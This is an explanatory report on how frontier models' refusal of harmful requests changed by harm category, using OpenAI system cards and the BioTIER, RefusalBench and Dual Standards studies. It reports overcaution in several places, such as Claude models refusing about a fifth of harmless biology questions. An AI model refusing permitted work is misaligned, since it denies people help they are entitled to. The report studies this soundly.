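# How Frontier Language Models' Compliance with Harmful Requests Changed by Harm Category

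## What does it mean to compare compliance across harm categories?

Frontier language models are the most capable text-writing AI systems available at a given time. They include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which run the ChatGPT app. Developers train these models to answer nearly all requests but refuse a few, such as requests for help in making a weapon. The line between the two has shifted from release to release, and not always in the same direction. In *BioTIER*, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused roughly one in ten hazardous biology questions and the Gemini 3 models refused about half (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s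 new plan to allow adults-only erotica*. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and by March 2026 had shelved it indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Comparing these two cases takes some care, because the biology result is a measured change in behaviour, the erotica plan was only a stated intention, and they come from different companies.

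A harm category is a class of harmful request that developers and outside testers score separately, such as weapons-relevant biology, sexual content, self-harm, hate, cybercrime or fraud. A direct request is a plain request for harmful content, with no trick meant to defeat the safeguards. Someone who asks outright for a phishing email is making a direct request, while someone who hides the same request inside an elaborate role-play is attempting a jailbreak. The success rate of jailbreaks measures how well safeguards hold up under attack, not which requests the developer meant the model to refuse.

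In this report, compliance means giving a user the substance of what they asked for in a harmful request, with or without warnings. Some testers use the word for the opposite. Marshall and colleagues call a model compliant when it handles a prompt correctly, so their 96.4% "compliance" for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on dangerous prompts means that the model refused 96.4% of them.

### Two kinds of error

A model can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Avoiding both errors is hard because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. Anthropic gives the example of predicting how a genetic change will affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy, which uses harmless viruses to deliver genes, depends on this skill, and designing a dangerous virus might too.

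Testers need to count both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. For example, suppose someone sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in one category, then sends the same 200 to its successor.

| | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (of 100) | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 100) | 5 | 30 |
| Total refusals (of 200) | 85 | 125 |
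| Total errors (of 200) | 25 | 35 |

The successor refuses more harmful requests than its predecessor (95%, up from 80%), but it also refuses more harmless ones (30%, up from 5%) and is worse at telling the two apart. Youden's J, a standard measure of that ability, is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, whether it refuses everything or nothing. J falls from 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 to 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 with the successor, while the results for harmful requests alone would make the successor look safer.

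J gives the two errors equal weight, so it doesn't settle which model is preferable. Suppose one harmful answer is *w* times as bad as one needless refusal. The weighted total of errors is then 20*w* + 5 for the older model and 5*w* + 30 for its successor, so the successor is better whenever *w* is greater than 5/3. Most people would put *w* far above that for a question about making a pathogen more transmissible, but they might put it below for a racy short story. A developer could therefore accept the successor's pattern in one category and reject it in another without inconsistency.

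The mix of real requests matters too. If only one request in 100 is harmful, then over 10,000 requests the successor prevents 15 harmful answers and adds 2,475 needless refusals. (This overstates the nuisance in practice, since testers tend to choose harmless prompts that sit close to the line, and everyday questions mostly don't.)

Real models show the same pattern. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target. One task, for example, asks for a protein that binds to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein, or a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. They calculated J from how often models refused the lowest-risk and highest-risk versions. Of the models tested, xAI's Grok 4.20 was best at telling the two apart, with a J of 0.787, but it ranked seventh by overall refusal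 rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at catching the risky prompts.

A refusal that raises J may still turn away a toxin researcher with a good reason to ask, because even the highest-risk versions have a legitimate research framing. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with no such framing, which any well-behaved model should refuse. Grok 4.20 and all four Claude models refused these every time, so they differ in how they handle borderline cases.

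Other testers have found that needless refusals vary just as much. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI set-ups on routine biology tasks and on tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

All of these figures depend on what the grader counts as a refusal. Many answers fall between full help and a flat no. A safe completion, for example, helps as far as policy allows instead of refusing outright, and graders can reasonably disagree about how to classify it. Weidener and colleagues sorted answers into five classes. Across the whole test, 29.1% were direct refusals, 1.1% deflected to some other task, 1.3% had no usable content and 15.8% helped in part but left out something substantial. Counting only the first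 two classes as refusals gives a refusal rate of 30.2%. Adding the empty answers raises it to 31.5%, and adding the partial ones as well raises it to 47.3%. Marshall and colleagues used a simpler rule, under which a model has answered if its response contains the substance of what was requested, however many warnings surround it.

### The layers between a request and an answer

A chatbot's refusal can have several sources. The first is the developer's written policy. A usage policy lists what people may not do with the model. A safety framework is a separate published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. Once a model may have reached a threshold, the developer must add safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one threshold, CB-1, as the point where a model could meaningfully help someone with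 a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

Training then teaches the model to follow the policy, though imperfectly. A model-level refusal is one that the model itself writes as a result of this training. Developers can later adjust the model's behaviour through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's first message. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, the company's own app, improved its responses, so the same trained model was stricter in the app than without those instructions.

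Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers and stop those they classify as dangerous. This is a system-level block, and the main model might have answered the request without it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a special code that the company's servers return when a classifier intervenes, so developers who connect their own software to Claude can tell these blocks from the model's own refusals. On the 15 prompts that any model should refuse, every Claude refusal that Weidener and colleagues recorded was a system-level block, so Claude's perfect scores don't show what the trained models would have written.

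A blocked request may still get an answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests flagged by its classifiers to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when it did so. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless requests. It had deliberately set them to flag requests broadly in biology and chemistry, where most requests went to the older model. Testers then had to decide whether to count the older model's answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

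The last layer is who is asking. Since January 2026 OpenAI has been rolling out a system that predicts users' ages and switches on extra protections, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. The model has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Fable 5.1, but looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The same question can therefore get different answers, and both can be correct. In Marshall and colleagues' test, a model should refuse 149 of the 398 dangerous prompts when they come from the general public, but could answer them for a verified researcher.

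A chatbot may answer a user's question in spring and decline the same question in summer. The developer may have rewritten its policy, retrained the model or added a classifier, or the age-prediction system may have classified the user as fifteen. The user can't tell which of these happened unless the developer announces the switch, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. But new training data cannot explain a refusal that came from a classifier, and a classifier can change overnight while the underlying model stays the same.

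### The same model through two doors

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the way users reach a model affects how moderated its answers are. They wrote 100 sensitive statements and questions, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech and sexuality, and 20 in a mixed group that included violence, drugs and crime. During one week in October 2025, they sent every item to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice, once through the web app and once through the developer interface (the API), which lets software send requests to a model without the app. Graders then judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, counting warnings and evasions as well as refusals.

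The app came out as the more moderated of the two, but by how much depended heavily on the grader.

| Grader | Gemini: app more moderated / interface more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated / interface more moderated |
|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators, working together | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

In the remaining pairs the grader found no difference or, in a few cases, the humans could not decide. The human counts are much too small to support a conclusion. GPT-4o's counts are weak evidence at best, because a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 9 would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the app and the interface were alike. Of these three graders, only Claude Haiku found a large gap, and it agreed with the humans on only 14% of ChatGPT's answers. The fourth grader, a small classifier, labelled each answer separately.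 It classed 86% of ChatGPT's app answers as moderated, against 26% of those through the interface. For Gemini the app had the lower rate, 78% against 89%.

Which version was stricter also varied by subject. On sexuality, GPT-4o rated Gemini's app as the more moderated version seven times as often as the interface, but on the mixed group of violence, drugs and crime, the interface was stricter. Lipphardt and colleagues included no harmless statements, so their results don't establish whether stricter moderation reflected better judgement or over-caution. They also put the same opening instruction in the system prompt for the interface but in the user's message for the app. This might account for some of the difference, though they could not determine the cause. The study is decent evidence that the app and the interface are not interchangeable, but weak evidence of how much they differ. Most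 large tests use the interface, so their figures may not match what people see in the app.

### Generations and trends

A generation, at its simplest, is a new numbered release in one developer's line, such as Gemini 3 after Gemini 2.5. Comparisons between generations should use models of similar rank, because size can matter as much as age. Marshall and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model of its generation, refused 41.1% of the dangerous biology prompts, while the larger models refused just over 90%. Comparing an old large model with a new small one would show an apparent loosening that did not come from a developer's decision.

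A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models they had first tested only weeks earlier, using identical prompts and grading. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%, while Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0% and GPT-5.5 from 67.2% to 52.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose 28 points, from 45.5% to 73.5%, without a new model generation. Almost all of its refusals were now blocks at the interface, whereas none had been before. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes such changes to developers modifying the safeguards around their models. Scores on harmless prompts moved by about two points at most, so Gemini's tightening did not lead to over-refusal. A careful comparison needs the version number, test date and route of access for each model.

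The comparison also needs the same prompts for the old and new models. If one model refuses 95% of a set of blatant requests and its successor refuses 80% of a set of subtle ones, nobody can tell which is stricter. The grading has to match too, because different grading produced the 30% and 47% figures from the same answers. So do the system prompts. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five of their models, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

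Refusal rates are hard to compare across harm categories because different categories can't be tested with identical prompts. A model that refuses 90% of one test's biology questions and 60% of another's hate prompts isn't necessarily stricter about biology, since the hate prompts may have been milder. It is reasonable to compare whether each category's refusal rate rose or fell between the same two models. The size of the change is less reliable, because a rate that starts at 97% has almost no room to rise.

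Policy changes make it harder to tell even whether compliance rose or fell. Suppose a developer decides to permit erotica for adults, and its models start writing it. A grader who applies the new policy will record no violations, so the score for sexual content will stay flat, while one who still applies the old policy will record a sharp rise in compliance.

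## What do developers' published scores show, category by category?

OpenAI releases its main models with a system card, a safety report that includes scores by harm category. The scores come from its Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations on subjects such as harassment, extremism and sex. Between GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), rule-breaking answers became rarer in seven of nine categories and more common in the other two, sexual content and extremism. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the categories diverged, mostly because some of the tests are small and OpenAI keeps changing them.

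### How OpenAI builds and scores the tests

The conversations resemble hard cases from real use of OpenAI's models. They are typically very long, and the earlier turns contain bad answers from past models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The model under test writes the next answer, and a grader checks it against OpenAI's policy for the category being tested. The score is the share of answers that do not break the policy, so a score of 0.822 for harassment means that 17.8% of the answers broke the harassment policy. These failure rates are easier to compare than the scores.

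These are not quite direct requests. If its predecessor has already responded badly in the conversation, a model may continue in the same way, even though it might have refused the same request in a fresh chat.

The failure rates are also a poor guide to everyday use. OpenAI used a hard test because its models were already scoring close to the maximum on an older one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns in ordinary conversations would break the harassment policy. The failure rate on the hard conversations was roughly 300 times as high.

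OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. This favours later models, since a new model can score better just by making different mistakes. Some of the improvement over the oldest models in the tables may come from this selection, but the system cards don't give enough detail to tell how much.

The benchmarks also do not measure over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI runs the tests without its system-level safeguards, which might block some of the model's harmful output before it reached a user. Biological weapons and cybersecurity are tested separately, so these scores would not reflect any increase in refusals in those areas.

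### Four models side by side

The April 2026 card has scores for four models in one table. These are the failure rates in every category except self-harm.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.4% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 17.8% |
| Violence (graphic gore) | 20.0% | 12.3% | 16.9% | 15.4% |
| Hate | 19.2% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.4% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
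| Sexual content | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Help with violent crime | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Help with non-violent crime | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Harassment failures, for example, fell by 10.4 percentage points between those releases and by only 1.2 points over the next two. After GPT-5.2, failures fell in two of these eight categories, stayed level in one and rose in five. It is fair to say that OpenAI's models got stricter between the first and last columns, but not steadily.

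OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 to be on a par with GPT-5.4 and wrote that, for most categories, the regressions "are not statistically significant". Six of the nine categories, including self-harm, got worse between the two models, but OpenAI did not say which of these regressions were significant.

Some arithmetic helps here. The card gives scores without saying how many conversations lie behind them, but only certain fractions round to the published figures. The smallest set that fits all of OpenAI's extremism scores from April to August 2026 has 53 conversations. If that is the true size, the jump from 0% to 7.5% consists of four conversations. Two equally strict models would produce a split at least that lopsided about 12% of the time, so the most dramatic change in the table could easily be noise. (The set could be a multiple of 53, in which case the evidence would be stronger.)

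The sexual content scores in the April table are consistent with a set of 134 conversations, of which the four models failed 9, 8, 9 and 10. If so, a rise from 6.7% to 7.5% is only one more failure, and I consider that row flat. The fall in harassment failures is much larger and is among the hardest changes between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 to attribute to chance.

GPT-5.5's failure rate in the hate category was 13.2%, more than double GPT-5.4's. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Its policy allows such translations, which a moderator might need, for example, to understand a hateful post in another language. The grader had marked them as violations, so the apparent loosening on hate was a grading error.

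### Why the cards cannot be joined together

OpenAI's later cards contain new scores for old models, and the gap between a model's old and new scores is often larger than the gap between one generation of models and the next. Combining the scores from each card into one long series could therefore be misleading. The table compares the failure rates that OpenAI published for the same two models at different times. The last column comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

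| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking, Nov 2025 card | GPT-5.1 Thinking, April 2026 card | GPT-5.5, April 2026 card | GPT-5.5, July 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with non-violent crime | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Help with violent crime | 6.6% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Harassment | 25.3% | 29.4% | 17.8% | merged with hate |
| Hate | 16.1% | 19.2% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Violence (graphic gore) | 7.0% | 20.0% | 15.4% | 20.0% |
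| Sexual content | 10.5% | 6.7% | 7.5% | 5.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.9% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.1 that reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.860 for non-violent crime in November 2025 and 0.990 in April 2026. Its score for violence was lower in April, at 0.800 compared with 0.930 in November.

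Combining scores from the November and April cards gives a very misleading trend for both violence and non-violent crime. Violence failures fell across the four models that OpenAI scored together. They appear to have nearly tripled if GPT-5.5's 15.4% in the April card is compared with the 5.4% in the November card for GPT-5 Thinking, the model before GPT-5.1. Failures on non-violent crime went from 1.0% to 0.7% across the four models, but combining the cards makes them appear to have fallen from 13.5% to 0.7%.

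In the April card, OpenAI warned only that values "may vary slightly" from those at launch, which hardly describes a 13-point gap. By July, it was telling readers not to treat scores from earlier cards as directly comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It didn't explain which of these changes had affected any particular score.

Even a single table can mix old and new measurements. In the July table, the scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match April's to the third decimal place in every category, while GPT-5.5's scores changed in every category except extremism. OpenAI apparently reused the April scores for the three older models and retested GPT-5.5.

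This matters most for hate, because in July OpenAI merged its harassment test into its hate test to remove overlaps. GPT-5.1 had failed 29.4% of the harassment conversations and 19.2% of the hate ones, so a merged test should normally give a figure in between, but the July table still lists 19.2%. Failures in the hate row fall from 19.2% to zero, but the first and last figures come from different tests. Harassment, which had the highest failure rate of any category in April, no longer has its own row.

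The categories' names can also be misleading. In July OpenAI renamed "violence" as "gore" and explained that the test had always covered only graphic or gratuitously gory content, not violent role-play or help with planning an attack. The fall in the failure rate from 20.0% to 15.4% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 therefore means that the models wrote gruesome descriptions less often. Help with violence is counted in the violent crime row, where failures were already below 5%.

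### GPT-5.6 and the exception for gore

OpenAI seems to have run new tests on both GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models for the July card, so the card's most reliable comparison is between them. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, Sol (the largest), Terra and Luna.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic gore | 20.0% | 29.2% | 40.0% | 41.5% |
| Help with violent crime | 6.0% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
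| Help with non-violent crime | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Sexual content | 5.6% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.2% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Extremism | 7.5% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Hate, including harassment | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI concluded that the new models behave much like the old ones except on gore. The gore scores are consistent with a set of 65 conversations, of which GPT-5.5 failed 13, Sol 19, Terra 26 and Luna 27. All three new models failed more often than GPT-5.5, and the two smaller ones, Terra and Luna, failed about twice as often. Together, these results are stronger evidence of a change than Sol's six extra failures would be alone.

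The card does not explain the change. OpenAI probably didn't relax the rules deliberately, because answers that a new rule permitted would no longer count as failures. More likely, its training enforced the gore policy less firmly than before, either by accident or because OpenAI gave other goals priority. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), had no objection to gore for users who want it, but worried that if OpenAI can't control gore, as the score suggests, something else may be going wrong. I find the worry reasonable, although the other rows in the July table give it little support.

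OpenAI also tried to forecast how Sol would behave in everyday use. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer for each, and labelled the results automatically. It had GPT-5.5 write new answers in the same way, so that quirks of the method wouldn't skew the comparison. On average, it expected about as many violations from Sol as from GPT-5.5.

Sexual content was an exception. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% of turns to 0.07%, but Sol did very slightly better than GPT-5.5 in this category on the hard conversations. Both results can be right, because a model may handle hard conversations well and still be a little more permissive in ordinary ones.

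The forecast benefits from using an ordinary mix of requests, but it's still shaky. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold (10%) and didn't correct for testing many categories at once, which makes a false alarm more likely. When it checked the method against GPT-5.5's real behaviour, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. A 40% rise is larger than that typical error, but not by much. Mowshowitz thought more sexual output was probably an improvement.

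A separate set of tests, in which the harmful request combines text with an image, shows faint signs of the same drift. Failures on erotic requests rose from 0.1% for GPT-5.1 to 0.2%, 1.0%, 1.3% and then 1.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the small regressions in these image tests statistically insignificant, but the pattern is suggestive because each new model did slightly worse than the one before.

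### ChatGPT's quick models

The models in the tables so far reason before answering. Until August 2026, many ChatGPT users instead got quicker answers from OpenAI's Instant models. OpenAI then replaced those models with versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna that it tested at their lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports scores for the new versions and their predecessors.

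| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with non-violent crime | 6.6% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Help with violent crime | 9.9% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Sexual content | 11.2% | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.8% | 17.1% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| Graphic gore | 18.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% |
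| Extremism | 5.7% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Hate, including harassment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Failures on non-violent crime fell with every version, but failures on sexual content rose by almost half, dropped to about 1% with a single update, and then climbed back to 8.6%. Three of those five versions were named GPT-5.5 Instant, so a tester who noted only the model's name could have recorded a failure rate of either 16.4% or 1.1%.

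The November 2025 card shows a similar pattern. It compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant with its October update and with GPT-5.1 Instant. Failures on non-violent crime fell from 30.0% to 19.3% and then to 14.7%. Failures on sexual content fell from 21.8% to 4.9% and then rose to 8.3%. The levels in the two cards aren't comparable, but each series comes from one card. In both cards, failures on non-violent crime fell steadily, while failures on sexual content fell sharply and then partly rose again. I think this is better evidence of divergence than the April table, because the changes are large and the pattern appears twice.

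OpenAI found statistically significant differences between the August version of Sol and the June update only on gore and sexual content, and Sol was worse on both. Luna differed significantly only on gore, where its failure rate of 13.5% was the lowest in the table. The version of Luna in the July card failed 41.5% of the gore conversations. OpenAI warns in the August card against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards, and the versions and reasoning settings differ, so the drop doesn't prove that OpenAI fixed the problem in four weeks.

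OpenAI wrote that it applies an extra system-level safeguard to keep graphic erotica from reaching users, so they may not have seen the looser behaviour on sexual content.

OpenAI applies a stricter standard for teenagers, and the August card introduced a separate set of tests for users under 18. Sol failed these slightly less often than the June update did, at 2.9% against 3.8% for sexual content and 12.8% against 16.8% for gore. Both failure rates had risen for adults. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences in the teenage scores, so they don't establish that the model became stricter with teenagers while it loosened for adults.

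### What a flat score for sexual content can hide

OpenAI grades answers against its policy at the time of the test, so a score can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes a lot. Suppose a test has 100 conversations that invite sexual writing. The older model writes an explicit scene in seven of them, all forbidden by the policy. The developer then allows most such scenes between adult characters. Its next model writes explicit scenes in 40 conversations, of which the new policy allows 33 and forbids seven. Both models score 0.93, although the second wrote explicit scenes in nearly six times as many conversations.

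The nearly equal failure rates of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 on sexual content are therefore compatible with no change in behaviour, a large increase in permitted sexual writing, or a decrease. The simulated rise of 40% has the same limit because it also covers only disallowed content. Telling these possibilities apart would require grading old and new models against one fixed rule, or counting how often each writes a sexual scene when asked.

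The same caution applies to improvements, because a developer can lower a model's failure rate without retraining it by narrowing a policy, or raise the rate by widening one. The translation mistake had this effect by accident, on a small scale. The grader applied a stricter rule on hate than OpenAI's own, which made GPT-5.5 look more permissive than it was. Policies on sexual content, gore and hateful language seem more exposed to this problem than those on help with violent crime, because developers can reasonably disagree about whether a gruesome scene or an erotic story does any harm.

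### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI changed the measure again in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate" that covers the model's actions as well as its answers, which matters for models that can operate software. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all the safety evaluations. Two smaller models that followed later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored about the same as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. GPT-6 Sol did worse on extremism and GPT-6 Luna on sexual content involving minors, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both improved significantly on the image test for erotic content, reversing at least some of the earlier gradual increase.

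The Astra card also covers over-refusal, which the benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI plotted how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, and Astra beat both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the two measures together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the harmful requests as a mix of challenging cases from real use and human testers' attempts to provoke bad answers. If the result holds up, Astra didn't get its better scores just by refusing more. But the result combines all categories, and a model could become more helpful overall while refusing more harmless requests in one of them.

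OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A review on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, found that GPT-6 Astra's scores were already close to the maximum in every category except gore. Further tightening in those other categories would barely change the scores. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks when scores on its previous tests came close to the maximum. If it replaces them for the same reason, it will need to run the older models on the new tests too so that the scores can be compared.

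## How much more often do models refuse questions about biological and chemical weapons?

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks leave out weapons-relevant biology, so the best evidence comes from outside testers. They found that Google's and OpenAI's newer models refuse hazardous biology questions several times as often as those companies' older ones. Anthropic's larger models refuse nearly all such questions, so their refusal rates can't rise much further, while Mistral's models refuse about one in ten. Some of the increase has since reversed, and some of the new refusals were of questions that no model should refuse. There is much less evidence on chemical weapons.

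### How BioTIER works

Marshall and colleagues built BioTIER from 542 prompts hand-written by 15 specialists with PhDs in subjects such as virology and biosecurity. Each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Subject matter | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the riskiest topics, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens | Nobody, apart from vetted safety testers |
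| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

A model's refusal score is the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that it refuses. Its answer score is the share of the 144 Related Biology prompts that it answers. Sixty of those 144 are deliberately borderline questions about harmless or widely known information on subjects such as virology, biosafety and the history of bioweapons.

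Between April and June 2026, Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. They used a high reasoning setting where the model had one, and added no tools, earlier conversation or jailbreaks. The prompts range from one casual line to several paragraphs of research background. Some name no organism, so a model can't do well just by spotting keywords.

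If the developer's server returned a code showing that it had refused or filtered the request, that counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the answer contained the specific substance of the request. A vague answer on a related subject counted as a refusal. When a model returned no answer, the graders used its written reasoning instead, and if that was missing too, the response counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed about 96% of the time.

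The score doesn't measure how dangerous an answer is. A model that describes a method that wouldn't work still counts as answering, so Marshall and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on the information a user could get. This probably makes the oldest models look more dangerous than they were, since a weak model that answers everything may know little that could cause harm.

### Old models against new ones

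The table gives the share of hazardous prompts that each model or series refused.

| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 series: 9–12% | Gemini 3.x series: 45–54% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 series: 11–26% | GPT-5 series: 47–73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1: just above 90% | Claude Opus 4.8: 94.9% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning: 77.3% | Grok 4.20: 80.2% |
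| DeepSeek | V3.1: 5.6% | V4 Pro: about 19% |
| Mistral | Medium 3.1: 9–10% | Medium 3.5: 9–10% |

(The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is an estimate, based on the 322 prompts that it answered in most of its ten runs.)

All of these scores, including those for older models, come from the spring of 2026. The comparison is fair in one way, because every model faced the same prompts and graders. But the older models were tested with whatever safeguards their developers had around them in 2026, which may differ from the ones they launched with.

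Google's models show the clearest increase in refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often than the 2.5 models, and none of its refusals in May were system-level blocks, so the difference came from the model's own responses. The increase didn't continue within the new series. Gemini 3 Flash, a December 2025 preview, refused 54.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a February 2026 preview, refused 45.5%.

OpenAI's models became much stricter about biology once, around the time they began to reason at length before answering, and their refusal rates have stayed roughly level since. This happened earlier than the model names in the table suggest, because OpenAI released its reasoning models as a separate line before GPT-5. The first, o1, refused about 65% of the hazardous prompts, against about 22% for GPT-4o. Two later ones, o3 and o3-pro, refused 73.1% and 76.1%. GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and no full-size successor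 has refused more. The low end of the GPT-5 range, 46.9%, belongs to a small model, GPT-5 mini.

Claude Opus 4 already refused most of the 398 hazardous prompts, so later Opus models had little room to improve. It answered 38 in most runs, and Opus 4.7 answered 20, a drop of about 4.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, which lacks Anthropic's strongest safeguards, refused only 28.1%.

At the low end, Mistral's three models refused between 9.1% and 10.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest score of all 52 models. RefusalBench also found few refusals from both companies' models. Weidener and colleagues sent each model the benchmark's 15 plainly harmful prompts five times, and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts.

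The models that still rarely refuse limit how much protection the strictest models' rising refusal rates can provide. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts in most runs, and only ten prompts drew consistent refusals from all 52 models. Stricter Gemini and GPT models still matter, because Google's and OpenAI's best models have more knowledge than the permissive ones and would give better help. But Marshall and colleagues point out that models with freely downloadable weights, which are mostly permissive, are steadily becoming more capable.

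Refusals also rose unevenly within biology. On one high-risk topic, which Marshall and colleagues left unnamed for safety, most models answered all 12 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model tested, answered six, although it refused much more often on other topics. This one topic accounted for more than 40% of the errors that the four strictest models made on hazardous prompts.

### What the extra refusals cost

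Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The models that refused more of them were largely Anthropic's Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7%, Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%, and Anthropic's other models refused between 11% and 14%.

These refusals were concentrated among the close-to-the-line prompts. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of those 60 prompts (38%) but only 10 of the other 84 (12%). Opus 4.7 consistently refused 21 of the 60 (35%) and 7 of the 84 (8%). A student would usually have got an answer about cell biology, but often not about how pathogens evolve. Claude models were also more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

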